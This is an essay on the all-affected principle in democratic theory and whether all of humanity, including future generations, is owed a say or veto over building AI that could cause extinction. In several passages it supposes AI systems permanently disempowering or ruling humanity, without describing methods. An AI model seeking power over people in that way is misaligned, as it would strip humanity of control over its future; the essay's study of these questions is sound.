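# The all-affected principle when an AI catastrophe would affect everyone and future generations

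## What the all-affected principle says and why AI catastrophe strains it

The all-affected principle is the claim in democratic theory that everyone affected by a decision should have influence over it. Theorists use it to work out who should take part in a decision. Most countries go by citizenship instead, so foreigners mostly do not vote on national matters. Under the all-affected principle, a border matters only if a decision's effects stop there, and many effects do not. Perhaps the hardest case is the decision whether, and how, to build artificial intelligence that could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. Everyone alive has a stake in that decision, and people not yet born may too.

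### From Roman guardians to Robert Dahl

The all-affected principle originated in a rule about guardians. In 531 the emperor Justinian issued a law that when a ward had several guardians at once, their joint guardianship could end only if all of them agreed, so that what touched them all in the same way would be approved by all. The Latin tag is *quod omnes tangit*, "what touches all". Medieval lawyers later extended the rule to government. According to Liberty Fund's *Magna Carta* (2015), they used it to explain why representatives in early parliaments could bind the people who had sent them. These lawyers read old texts for the underlying reasoning, and in this one they found an idea about fair procedure that could apply well beyond guardianship. The ORB, an online collection of medieval sources, includes a writ of 1295 in which Edward I of England cites the maxim to the Archbishop of Canterbury.

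In Roman law, "all" meant a short list of named people whose rights the law already recognized, but modern versions of the principle have no such list.

Modern discussion usually starts with the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government". Dahl thought this was very likely the best general rule of inclusion available, but he almost immediately raised doubts about it, which Fung and Gray (2024) review in *The All-Affected Principle*. One doubt was whether a city must change its electorate from one vote to the next if a decision about schools affects two residents and a decision about zoning affects a third. Another was whether people who pay more tax should have more say. A friend in Latin America had also told Dahl, half seriously, that people there ought to vote in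 US elections because of how US politics affects their countries.

Fung and Gray suspect that some of these supposed absurdities are strengths, because they show where territorial democracy fails people, as on trade, pollution and climate. They also point out that Dahl wrote only about governments, while most of the theorists in the volume they introduce extend the principle to companies, charities and even individuals. Without that extension, the principle would not apply to an AI company.

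### Who decides who decides

In 1983 another political scientist, Frederick Whelan, named the underlying difficulty the boundary problem: a group cannot vote on who belongs to it without already assuming an answer. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings had made the same point in 1956: "The people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." If a country holds a referendum on whether foreign residents may vote, for example, someone must first decide whether they can vote in that referendum. A second body could rule on that, but someone would have to choose its members, and Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, notes that this regress has no natural end.

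Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the boundary problem, because democracy is a method for groups to make decisions and so presupposes a group. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that this confuses a method with an ideal. A voting method cannot determine who votes, but the ideal that makes people want voting might. Read as an ideal, the all-affected principle is a standard for judging how well existing arrangements do, and it does not require a new electoral roll for every decision.

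An example from Arrhenius makes the all-affected principle hard to give up. The US government wants to test a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, either over Nevada, where the fallout would injure Americans, or next to the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. It holds a referendum, and US citizens choose the border. Hardly anyone would call this procedure flawless, but it was if existing borders determine who gets a say. Mexicans might need a vote, or Americans might simply have a duty not to poison them. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues against extending the vote in this way. Song's reason is that democracy needs political equality and some solidarity among its members, and an electorate that expands to include the whole world, or changes with every issue, would have trouble sustaining either.

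The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which says that only people bound by the decision-maker's rules or authority are owed a say. Dahl himself offered a version in 1989, for "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association". Miller thinks this principle is better in general, because laws backed by force shape a person's whole life and carry a risk of domination, and a vote gives some protection against that risk. The principle also seems narrower, though the political theorist Robert Goodin has pointed out that states now criminalize terrorism and drug trafficking wherever in the world they happen, which formally subjects nearly everybody to nearly everybody else's laws. Miller replies that a law that never actually shapes a person's options doesn't subject them in the way that matters.

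Warren (2017) raises a different objection in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, arguing that the all-subjected principle is tidy because it leaves out harms that are not imposed through law. AI development can cause such harms. A company in San Francisco that trains a dangerous model gives no orders to people in Lagos or Lima, so under the all-subjected principle it owes them no say. If the model came to rule them, they would be subjected in the fullest sense, but long after the decision to build it.

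### Why being affected might earn a say

Miller sorts the usual defenses of the all-affected principle into two kinds, one of which concerns the protection of interests. People who take part in a decision can push it toward what is good for them, and decision-makers who never hear from them are likely to overlook their interests. Miller finds this defense weaker than it sounds, since a minority can speak up and still lose every vote. Giving affected people a say would also sometimes spoil the decision. Job candidates, for example, have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand impartial consideration instead.

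The other defense appeals to self-government. Warren starts from the intuition that people want a say in whatever significantly affects their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they cannot control. This gives people a claim to take part even when the deciders mean well or the decision goes against them. The argument also concerns legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it. People who lost after a fair hearing have a reason of this kind that those shut out of the decision may lack. Miller doubts that having interests at stake is enough to create a claim to take part, and argues that it entitles people to fair treatment by the group that decides but not to membership in it.

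Warren restricts the principle to effects on a person's capacity for self-determination and self-development. This answers a well-known objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several suitors love the same person. That person's choice of whom to marry affects all of them, but none of them should get a vote. For Warren, a vote would override the self-determination that the principle is meant to serve.

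The restriction does not exclude AI catastrophe, since death and permanent loss of control damage self-determination about as badly as anything could. The argument from protecting interests fits less neatly. Excluding people from a decision is usually dangerous because those who decide escape the harm, whereas the staff of an AI company would die along with everyone else. But they also stand to gain far more than most people if things go well, and they may accept risks that others would refuse.

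### Asking a group that can be found

Consulting the people affected is now a standard recommendation for ordinary AI harms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of AI risks, describes how this is done. Developers talk to the communities that will use a system or live with its results about what could go wrong for them. Everyday users look for harms together in crowd audits, the public has a channel for reporting problems, and databases collect the incidents.

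Amsterdam tried something like this with Smart Check, an algorithm for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city had roughly 35,000 welfare recipients and a now-defunct Participation Council of 15 recipients, advocates and other representatives. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials presented the plan to the council in the fall of 2021. In March 2022 the council told them to drop it, because members thought the intrusion was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables from the model and went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot could not rule out discrimination. The responsible alderman halted the project that November.

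The claimants' representatives improved the design but lost on the main question, though the city's politicians later came round to much the same worry. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) warns of "participation-washing", where organizations invite people in without giving them any real power. Asking the claimants was still worthwhile, because outsiders can misjudge their views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how far recipients trust AI, even when offered a reward for guessing realistically.

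### What counts as an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an outcome caused by AI that kills or permanently disempowers all or most of humanity. Usage varies, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population and allow recovery. It uses "existential" for permanent outcomes, including extinction, lasting disempowerment by AI systems and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. AI catastrophe as defined here falls into this second category.

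If humanity survives an AI catastrophe, future people may live worse or less free lives because of it. Someone born in 2150 into a world run by AI systems could object that nobody considered the people who would have to live in it. If the catastrophe causes extinction, nobody will be born later to object, and philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can be affected at all.

Both cases came up, though not always clearly distinguished, in a public dispute that began on September 8, 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, agreed in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and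 said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the warnings alongside critics' charge that the companies were hyping their products.

Other estimates soon circulated, though not all were for the same outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected that superintelligence without more robust alignment would lead to permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die". That outcome would leave some survivors, so humanity might not go extinct.

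By contrast, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The Pentagon also rejected the warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). If LeCun is right, there is no extinction risk to consult humanity about. But nobody has measured these probabilities, and whoever makes the decision also chooses whose estimate to act on. Coxon's complaint was partly about this. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) summarizes it as the view that private companies should not make such a decision alone, which is close to the all-affected principle, though it doesn't use the name.

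### Where the usual pattern breaks

The same problem arises outside AI. Fung and Gray open with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas uses an enormous gun to fire sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get milder weather or escape rising seas, while others get worse storms. Texas is too libertarian to care, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. Foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers. Fung and Gray then suppose a well-governed United States whose people expect to gain on balance and support the scheme. Even when every domestic procedure works, the people harmed abroad still have no say. The all-affected principle implies that everyone in the world should have had a say before the billionaire fired the gun.

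AI catastrophe shares that structure but lacks most of what made consultation in Amsterdam manageable. The affected group there was large but identifiable, and 15 people could speak for it with some authority. Humanity has no participation council. Miller's remedy for the job candidates, an impartial committee that weighs their interests for them, isn't available either, because everyone who could serve on the committee would also be affected.

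Some of the people an AI catastrophe would affect do not exist yet, so they cannot attend a meeting, file a complaint or correct a spokesperson who misrepresents them. If people misjudge what benefit recipients in their own time think, their guesses about people in the twenty-second century deserve even less confidence, and nobody can check them. Crowd audits and incident databases do not help much, because they mostly rely on harms that have already happened. A city can switch off a biased welfare algorithm after someone reports it, but nobody would be left to report an extinction, and people who had been permanently disempowered could not act on a report.

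It is also harder to know whom to petition than it was with Smart Check, which had one owner, overseen by a city council. A few competing companies and governments decide how to build the most capable AI. The Next Web describes the result as a trap in which people inside the companies believe the risk is real, but also believe that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least. Governments can intervene. The same account says that in June 2026 the White House invoked national security authority to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide. One government, accountable to one country's voters, made that decision for the whole world.

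Nobody can hold a hearing for eight billion people, so proposals for consulting them tend to rely on sampling. A civic lottery, also called sortition, randomly selects members of the public, usually with adjustments to match the population on traits such as age and sex. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen this way that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Amsterdam's council seated people because of their connection to welfare, but when everyone is affected, a random sample of the public is also a sample of the affected, or at least of those now alive in the places where the lottery is held.

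## Choosing which version of the principle to apply

The all-affected principle, as stated so far, is too vague to guide the design of a consultation. Fung and Gray find that versions of it differ in six ways: whose decisions it covers, which of those decisions it covers, what kind of influence people get, how that influence is divided, what counts as being affected, and how large a role the principle plays. When a risk affects everyone, some of these choices become easy and others become harder.

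### What each choice yields

Goodin's version, like Dahl's, is too narrow for AI because it covers only governments. Under it, people would have a say over whether a state permits a training run but not over whether a company starts one.

It is less obvious which of a company's decisions should count. A company may never explicitly decide to build AI that could kill everyone. It may buy more chips, train a somewhat larger model, and let that model do more of the research, without any single step looking momentous. Some of the theorists in Fung and Gray's volume want to apply the principle to power rather than explicit decisions, so that it also covers the background conditions that determine which options are available. That version fits AI better, but people can't vote on background conditions. A workable compromise might be to apply the principle to steps that noticeably raise the risk,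 such as training a model far more capable than any before it, although people will disagree about which steps qualify.

People can influence a decision by voting, but also by speaking at a council meeting, marching, writing an article or joining a union. Fung and Gray add a passive kind of influence, in which the law obliges decision-makers to review how their choices will affect others. The weaker kinds are much easier to extend to eight billion people. Within a month, a company could publish an assessment of the risk it imposes on everyone, but nobody could organize a world election that quickly. However, publishing the assessment wouldn't oblige the company to change its plans.

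The principle can divide influence in two main ways. The first gives an equal vote to everyone whom a decision affects above some threshold. A catastrophe would put everyone over any threshold, so every living person would get one vote. The second gives more influence to people with more at stake. Its implications for AI are much less clear, because the risk of dying is not the only thing at stake.

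Angell and Huseby (2020) note that a complete version of the principle must also say whether every interest counts or only especially important ones, and whether a decision must actually, probably or just possibly affect someone. Staying alive is an important interest by any standard, so the first choice matters less here than the second. If only people actually affected count, nobody qualifies until the catastrophe happens, and then it is too late. If only people probably affected count, even a 10% chance of extinction might leave everybody out. Counting people who are possibly affected includes everyone, but it also does so for countless trivial decisions. It seems better to treat exposure to a serious risk as an effect in itself. For example, someone who lives downwind of a nuclear test has a legitimate complaint about it even if they never fall ill.

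The principle can serve as a tripwire, which only alerts people that something may be wrong. Further inquiry might then show that the real trouble is, say, a violation of rights. More ambitiously, it can be a yardstick for judging and designing institutions, and a few theorists, including Goodin and Warren, use it to justify democracy itself. A consultation on AI needs the yardstick, but its organizers do not have to settle what ultimately justifies democracy. A tripwire would only alert them to a problem that is already apparent. A few companies may be putting everyone at risk while hardly anyone outside them has influence.

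### How Goodin reaches a worldwide electorate

Whelan had noticed a circle in the principle. In 2007 Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, followed it to its end.

Suppose everyone whom a decision actually affects should get a vote. Who is affected depends on the outcome. If a company's board votes to train a dangerous model, everyone is at risk, but if it votes to build a better spellchecker instead, hardly anyone is. The outcome also depends on who votes, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until the voting was over.

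The obvious fix is to include everyone whom any option on the ballot would affect. If the dangerous model is on the ballot, that means everyone, whichever option wins. But choosing what goes on the ballot also affects people, even when a board votes only on spellcheckers. To avoid the same circularity in deciding who makes that choice, the principle has to include everyone whom any possible option could affect. Almost any decision-making body could in principle consider almost any proposal, so Goodin concludes that practically every person alive should be able to vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere".

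Goodin concedes that this is wildly impractical, and critics treat the impracticality as a reason to reject the principle. Warren lists their complaints in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*. The electorate would be so large that each person would have almost no say, and its members would have little solidarity. The principle would also require a world government, or some way for all of humanity to vote on every decision that affects anyone. The underlying oddity is that people with almost nothing at stake would get a vote, so Peruvians would help decide how Bavarians make sausages.

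The oddity disappears when everyone is at risk, because Peruvians have as much to lose from extinction as Californians do. If the dangerous model is on the ballot, the simple repair already includes everyone, without the step about agendas, the most extravagant in Goodin's argument. That step still matters because otherwise a company could escape the worldwide vote by never formally putting the dangerous option to a vote.

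The practical complaints are stronger. One vote among eight billion is a very small say, and Song's worry about solidarity applies in full. Limiting the vote to one question helps, but somebody would have to run it, and no existing body could make the companies obey the result. Warren replies that the absurdity arises only if every effect earns an equal vote. If influence depends on how much a decision affects someone's essential interests, and can take forms other than voting, the result is "institutionally demanding" but not absurd. That seems right about sausages, but it helps less with extinction, because everyone's most essential interest is at stake and Warren's own reasoning would give everyone a strong claim.

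In a paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), Goodin also argues that a worldwide electorate used to seem unnecessary because a territorial one included most of the people who should have had a vote. People who lived near each other dealt with each other more often, over more matters, more deeply and more predictably. Long-distance dealings have since made territory an unreliable guide to whom to include. AI catastrophe is an extreme example, because a model built by a company in California could kill everyone, including a farmer in Peru who had never dealt with the company.

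Another way to avoid a worldwide electorate is to restrict what a group may decide instead of expanding the group. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) holds that in an ideal world there need be no limits on who votes, but there should still be limits on what they vote about. Applied to AI, this might mean that no company, and perhaps no single country, may take a step that puts everyone at risk. Nobody would then need to organize a world election. But a prohibition would also affect everyone, including sick people whom advanced AI might have cured, and somebody would have to decide whether to impose it.

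### Whether a foreign company's AI subjects anyone to anything

Many people who find a worldwide electorate absurd prefer the all-subjected principle. Miller stresses that it protects people against domination. It should also keep the electorate stable, because laws bind the same people year after year.

The philosopher Vuko Andrić, in Bowman's volume, tries to derive from the meaning of democracy the principle that a decision should be made by exactly the people it binds or coerces. He argues that democracy is a group governing itself, and that to govern people is to bind or coerce them. In one of his examples, a state demolishes an old church to build housing, although foreign pilgrims hold the church sacred. The pilgrims care a great deal, but most people would not give them a vote.

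Other examples look worse for Andrić's view. If a state builds heavy industry where the wind will carry the smoke across a border, or goes to war with its neighbor, it does not govern the victims, so they would get no vote on the decision. Andrić replies that even if the victims of the war had been given votes, but were outnumbered and lost, the war would be no more acceptable, so their exclusion can't have been what made it wrong.

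This argument also applies to AI. If a worldwide majority voted to accept a 10% chance of extinction, the people who voted against it would still have a serious complaint, and they might reasonably ask for a veto. But the argument shows only that a vote isn't enough to justify such a decision. A fair trial cannot justify torture, but that doesn't mean defendants have no claim to a fair trial. The victims of the war may object both to the war and to not being asked about it.

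Goodin and Arrhenius, in the same volume, raise a different problem, which is that it is hard to say whom a law subjects. If a law limiting pollution binds only people who pollute, then under the all-subjected principle polluters should vote on it and people who drink the water should not. The same reasoning would let AI developers vote on AI safety law while excluding everyone else their models might kill. One could reply that the law binds everybody conditionally, because anyone who trained a dangerous model would have to follow it. But this would give the rest of the public a vote because they might one day run an AI company, when the right reason is that an AI company might kill them. If the condition applies to people in every country, it also brings back the worldwide electorate that the all-subjected principle was supposed to avoid.

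It is also hard to find anything that subjects people in Peru when a Californian company trains a model. Ludvig Beckman, another defender of the principle, understands law as an institutionalized system of norms, and a training run is not one. US law might apply to a Peruvian who hacked the company's data center to stop the training, but that possibility is too remote to meet Miller's test, which requires a law to actually shape a person's options.

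A better argument relies on people's future subjection to rules. Goodin and Arrhenius mention 17-year-old American men, who do not yet have to register for military conscription but will within a year. It would be strange to deny them a say just because the law does not apply to them yet. If future subjection counts, defenders of the principle have to specify how soon and how certain it must be. A fair chance of living under AI rule within a decade might qualify.

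But this works only for people who survive. If going to war with people does not govern them, then neither does killing them with AI. Andrić's account would therefore give people a claim to a say over AI that might rule them but not over AI that might exterminate them, which is backward. But a global ban on dangerous training would bind people in every country that joined it. So the all-subjected principle could give much of the world a say in whether to stop the training, but not in whether to start it.

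In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest that being subject to a law is best understood as one way of being affected, and that the all-subjected principle needs the all-affected principle to supplement it. This view is more convincing for AI catastrophe, since living under someone's rules can't be the only good reason to have a say.

### Equal votes or votes in proportion to stakes

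If everyone alive should have influence, the next question is how much each person should get. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes. A person's stake is how much better or worse one option is for them than another, measured by how well their life goes, not by money or strength of feeling. Equal votes are then right when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is a fair assumption for a national election.

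The proposal is less radical than it sounds. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that elections have always given people unequal weight, since citizens get one vote each and the rest of humanity gets none. They also argue that equal power can be disrespectful, because it lets a majority that hardly cares outvote a minority with a great deal to lose. Proportional power also gives people more control over their own lives, because it leaves a matter that concerns only one person to that person.

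They also prove that a weighted vote between two options picks the one with higher total well-being, provided that people vote for whichever option is better for them and each vote is weighted by the difference in that person's well-being between the two. The winning side's total weight is what its supporters gain, and the losing side's is what its supporters lose, so the gains exceed the losses. Anyone who wants to give priority to the badly off can first apply a concave function f to each person's well-being, which counts a gain for more when it goes to someone who has less. A person's weight is then |f(x) − f(y)|, where x and y are that person's well-being under the two options, and the winner is the option with the higher sum of f.

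This also prevents the cycles that can occur under ordinary majority voting, where a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People still have to vote, because the weights reflect only how much they have at stake, not which option they prefer.

Proportional power could perversely give the founders of AI companies extra votes because they stand to gain enormous fortunes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can mostly avoid this problem, since another billion dollars does little to improve a billionaire's life, and giving priority to the worse off further reduces the weight of that gain. They also oppose extra votes for experts, who they think should have to persuade people like anyone else.

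A person's stake depends on which options are being compared. Someone may care a lot about whether A or B is chosen but hardly at all about whether B or C is, so nobody can assign that person a single weight for the whole subject.

### Counting years of life

Although extinction would kill everyone, people don't have equal stakes in avoiding it, because some have more life left to lose. A 1% risk of extinction reduces the expected remaining life of someone with 60 years left by 0.6 years, and that of someone with 9 years left by 0.09 years. On those figures, the younger person has more than six times as much at stake.

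They leave out what AI might do for people if it goes well. Suppose, for illustration, that it brings medical advances that add five years to the life of anyone still alive when it arrives, and that building it ten years from now would carry no risk. The table gives the expected years each person gains or loses if the world builds it now instead of taking the alternative.

| Choice | 60 years left | 9 years left |
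|---|---|---|
| Build now at 1% risk, or never | +4.35 | +4.86 |
| Build now at 1% risk, or in ten years | −0.65 | +4.86 |
| Build now at 10% risk, or in ten years | −6.50 | +3.60 |

If the only alternative is never to build the AI, the two people agree and have similar stakes. If waiting is also possible, they disagree, because only the younger person will still be alive in ten years to enjoy the safer version. At a 1% risk, the older person's stake is about seven and a half times as large, so it would take eight people like the younger one to outvote one like the older one. At a 10% risk, the younger person has the larger stake.

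Proportional voting on AI has a serious problem. Experts disagree very widely about the risk, so whoever chose the official estimate would also be choosing how many votes each person got.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works through the same trade-off in much more detail, but he considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they have about 1,400, because it would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

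That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%, and the limits for young and old people would be further apart. Someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25% for another 20 years, while someone with 9 years left should accept up to 69%. With 1,400 years, both limits are above 95%.

Few people reason like this about their own lives. Bostrom accepts that most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Later versions of the model allow for such caution and for safety improving during a delay. In these versions, the best delay is often months or a few years, and much of the benefit comes from pausing just after the technology becomes available, when researchers can study the real system.

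Bostrom says that the best date for superintelligence differs from person to person. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want it sooner, because they have less to lose and may not be able to wait. Giving priority to the worse off usually strengthens the case for speed. That case weakens on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that life beyond about 70 adds little, because the young then still have a full life to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

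Self-interest, though, is a poor guide to what people want. An old person may prefer a delay for a grandchild's sake, and Bostrom notes that a young person may want to hurry for a parent's sake. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he reaches 65, calls Bostrom's kind of argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A weight calculated from Häggström's remaining years would not reflect that objection.

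Some people have proposed age weights that run the other way. After the Brexit referendum, some complained that older voters had decided something younger voters would live with for much longer. The philosopher Axel Gosseries, again in Bowman's volume, takes seriously the idea of giving older people's votes less weight. Democracies already exclude children by age, and unequal vote weights are common. In the 2019 European elections, for example, each Maltese member represented about 80,000 people and each German member more than 850,000. Gosseries examines one argument about how long people will keep living in a place and another about fairness between people with long and short lives, and finds neither conclusive.

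AI further weakens the argument about future years, because how long someone has left to live depends on the decision itself. If Bostrom's hopes came true, an 80-year-old might live with the result for another thousand years, so we can't tell from age alone who has more at stake.

For a consultation of living people, equal votes seem better. Stakes probably aren't equal, but weighting votes by stakes would make voting power depend on a disputed forecast before anyone had discussed it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves treat proportionality as a guideline rather than an exact formula. Organizers could follow it by making sure that people who are seriously ill or very young get a proper hearing, without giving them extra votes.

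### What is left when nobody is outside

Theorists mostly wanted the all-affected principle to distinguish people who should have a say in a decision from those who shouldn't. An AI catastrophe would affect everyone, so the principle gives the organizers of a consultation no basis for leaving anyone out.

The all-affected principle does imply that the present arrangement is badly wrong. Roughly 96% of humanity has no vote when the US government decides whether a dangerous model may run, and when a company's board decides, nearly all Americans are excluded too.

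The principle can also guide people who have no hope of a world vote. Fung and Gray compare their position to that of a democrat in a world where kings will rule for a long time, who can still ask what a king owes his subjects in the meantime. Someone who thinks no private company should hold this kind of power can likewise ask what the companies owe everyone else while they hold it. Presumably, the companies should at least tell people what the risks are and give them a way to object. Warren takes the lack of a body that could answer to everyone as a reason to create one, and cites the Paris climate agreement as a step in that direction.

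When people are chosen by lottery, equal influence means that every living person should have the same chance of selection, wherever they live. A lottery held in one country doesn't meet this standard, even if the people selected closely match the national population. They could still give their own government useful advice, but they would have no claim to represent the rest of the people at risk.

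## Deciding whether a say is enough or consent is needed

Someone picked in a fair worldwide lottery would have a say over AI, but the others picked could vote to accept a risk to that person's life over that person's objection. Whether a say is enough depends on what AI developers owe the people they put at risk. The term "a say" can also mean several things.

Suppose a company plans to train a model that, by its own estimate, has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a nurse in Manila opposes the training. If the company only has to consider her, it must count her possible death as a harm, which it can do without contacting her. If it has to hear her, she can object and get an answer, but the company can still go ahead. If she has a vote, her objection stops the training only when enough other people share it, whereas a veto would let her stop it alone.

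Under the all-affected principle, people are entitled to influence, which the nurse gets from a hearing or a vote. Requiring consent would give the nurse a veto. Miller's job candidates could claim only consideration, while a patient can refuse surgery. But a veto only lets the nurse accept or reject a plan somebody else wrote, and a person who speaks up while the company is still drafting the plan can sometimes change more.

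### The case for consent

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) contains the best-known version of the consent argument applied to AI. It opens with a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The potential benefits were far greater than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives were at risk instead of four, and nobody knew the probability of losing them. The driver also asked the passengers first, whereas Altman had not asked the people whose lives were at risk.

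The example rests on the principle that it is wrong to expose other people to a serious risk of death unless they agree to it. A driver who jumps the bridge against the family's wishes wrongs them even if the car lands safely. Developers of advanced AI expose everyone to a serious risk of death, by the estimates of several of their own leaders, and hardly anyone has agreed to it. It follows that the developers act wrongly even if the catastrophe never happens.

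In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) holds that people have a prima facie moral right that others not expose them to risks to their health or property. "Prima facie" means that the right holds unless something overrides it, and it is hard to specify what does.

### How small a risk needs no permission

Everyone imposes small risks on everyone else. As Hansson notes, anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the residents' chance of dying, and if each resident had an absolute right not to be exposed to that risk, nobody could drive. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) calls this the Paralysis Problem. It seems to rule out a right against risk unless someone can justify a threshold below which the right does not apply. Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could justify such a threshold. People who believe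 in property rights think stealing a penny violates them, and if tiny harms count, it is hard to see why tiny probabilities of harm shouldn't count too.

This is a real difficulty, but it does little to help AI companies' case, because some risks are clearly above any plausible threshold. Hansson reports that the usual proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. Hubinger's figure of 10% is 1,000 times as high as 1 in 10,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction they would accept from continued AI development. His own is 2%, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help, but even this is 200 times as high as 1 in 10,000.

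Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, and several companies release models every year. A Faust parameter also reflects only one person's tolerance for risk. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself, but everyone else is then exposed to the same risk. In practice, the least cautious developer decides how much risk the whole world bears.

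People like LeCun, who think the risk is practically zero, have a better reply, since nobody needs permission to impose no risk. But Hansson's revolver example suggests that their confidence may not be enough. Someone who has carefully checked a revolver and concluded that it is empty can still reasonably refuse to let another person point it at their head and pull the trigger. Higher stakes can justify reopening a question that seemed settled. Hansson adds that for people who aren't experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk.

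### What a universal veto would block

If n people decide independently and each agrees with probability p, the chance that they all agree is pⁿ. When p is 99.9%, a group of 1,000 is unanimous about 37% of the time. With the same p, about eight million out of eight billion people would refuse, and the chance of unanimity has nearly 3.5 million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. For a 50% chance that all eight billion agree, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about 1 in 11.5 billion.

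People don't really decide independently, and a good argument could win over millions at once. But it would have to win over everybody, including people who object on religious grounds, people who misread the question and people who hold out for money.

A universal veto is therefore a ban in practice, and it would apply to much more than AI. Hansson points out that one person could veto a second person's driving, and the second could veto the first's coal fire, until everyone had blocked everyone else in "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts this and agrees with Hansson that "informed consent" is the wrong name for any arrangement that individuals can't opt out of. So Häggström does not ask for an individual veto, although the taxi example suggests that each passenger has one. The paper's conclusion that the companies act impermissibly rests largely on the size of the risk and on safety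 tests that can't show it is small. Häggström wants the public to give "democratically legitimate collective consent", which differs from individual consent because people who lose a vote have not consented.

A defender of the veto could limit it to risks of killing everyone, so that it wouldn't block cars or coal fires. But the veto would then amount to a ban on building dangerous AI, and it would be simpler to argue for the ban directly.

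Even a limited veto on building advanced AI has a counterpart, because someone dying of a disease that the AI might cure could object to a decision not to build it. If everyone can veto both building and not building, both options are forbidden, yet the world has to take one of them. Hansson sees this as a general defect of requiring actual consent, which gives no guidance when every option carries risks that somebody refuses to bear.

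The veto on building seems stronger than the veto on waiting. A company that trains a dangerous model creates a new threat to other people, whereas waiting leaves patients with a disease they already had. Dying people have a claim to help, but not usually to help that gives every bystander a 10% chance of death. Waiting also lets us build later, though that won't help those who die in the meantime.

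However, an enforced ban also imposes on people, because it stops willing researchers from working on something that might save willing patients. Waiting is also dangerous if humanity would probably destroy itself without AI. A forum post, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, argues that anyone who is willing to risk extinction once for some benefit will be willing to do so again, until humanity goes extinct. The post makes an exception for cases where humanity would probably destroy itself anyway, and another for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny.

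One commenter replied that successful AI might end the series of gambles by making the world permanently safe. The commenter also thought that literal extinction from anything other than AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If that is right, Aaronson's reason for accepting 2% is much weaker, although a nuclear war or a pandemic could still kill billions of people without killing everyone.

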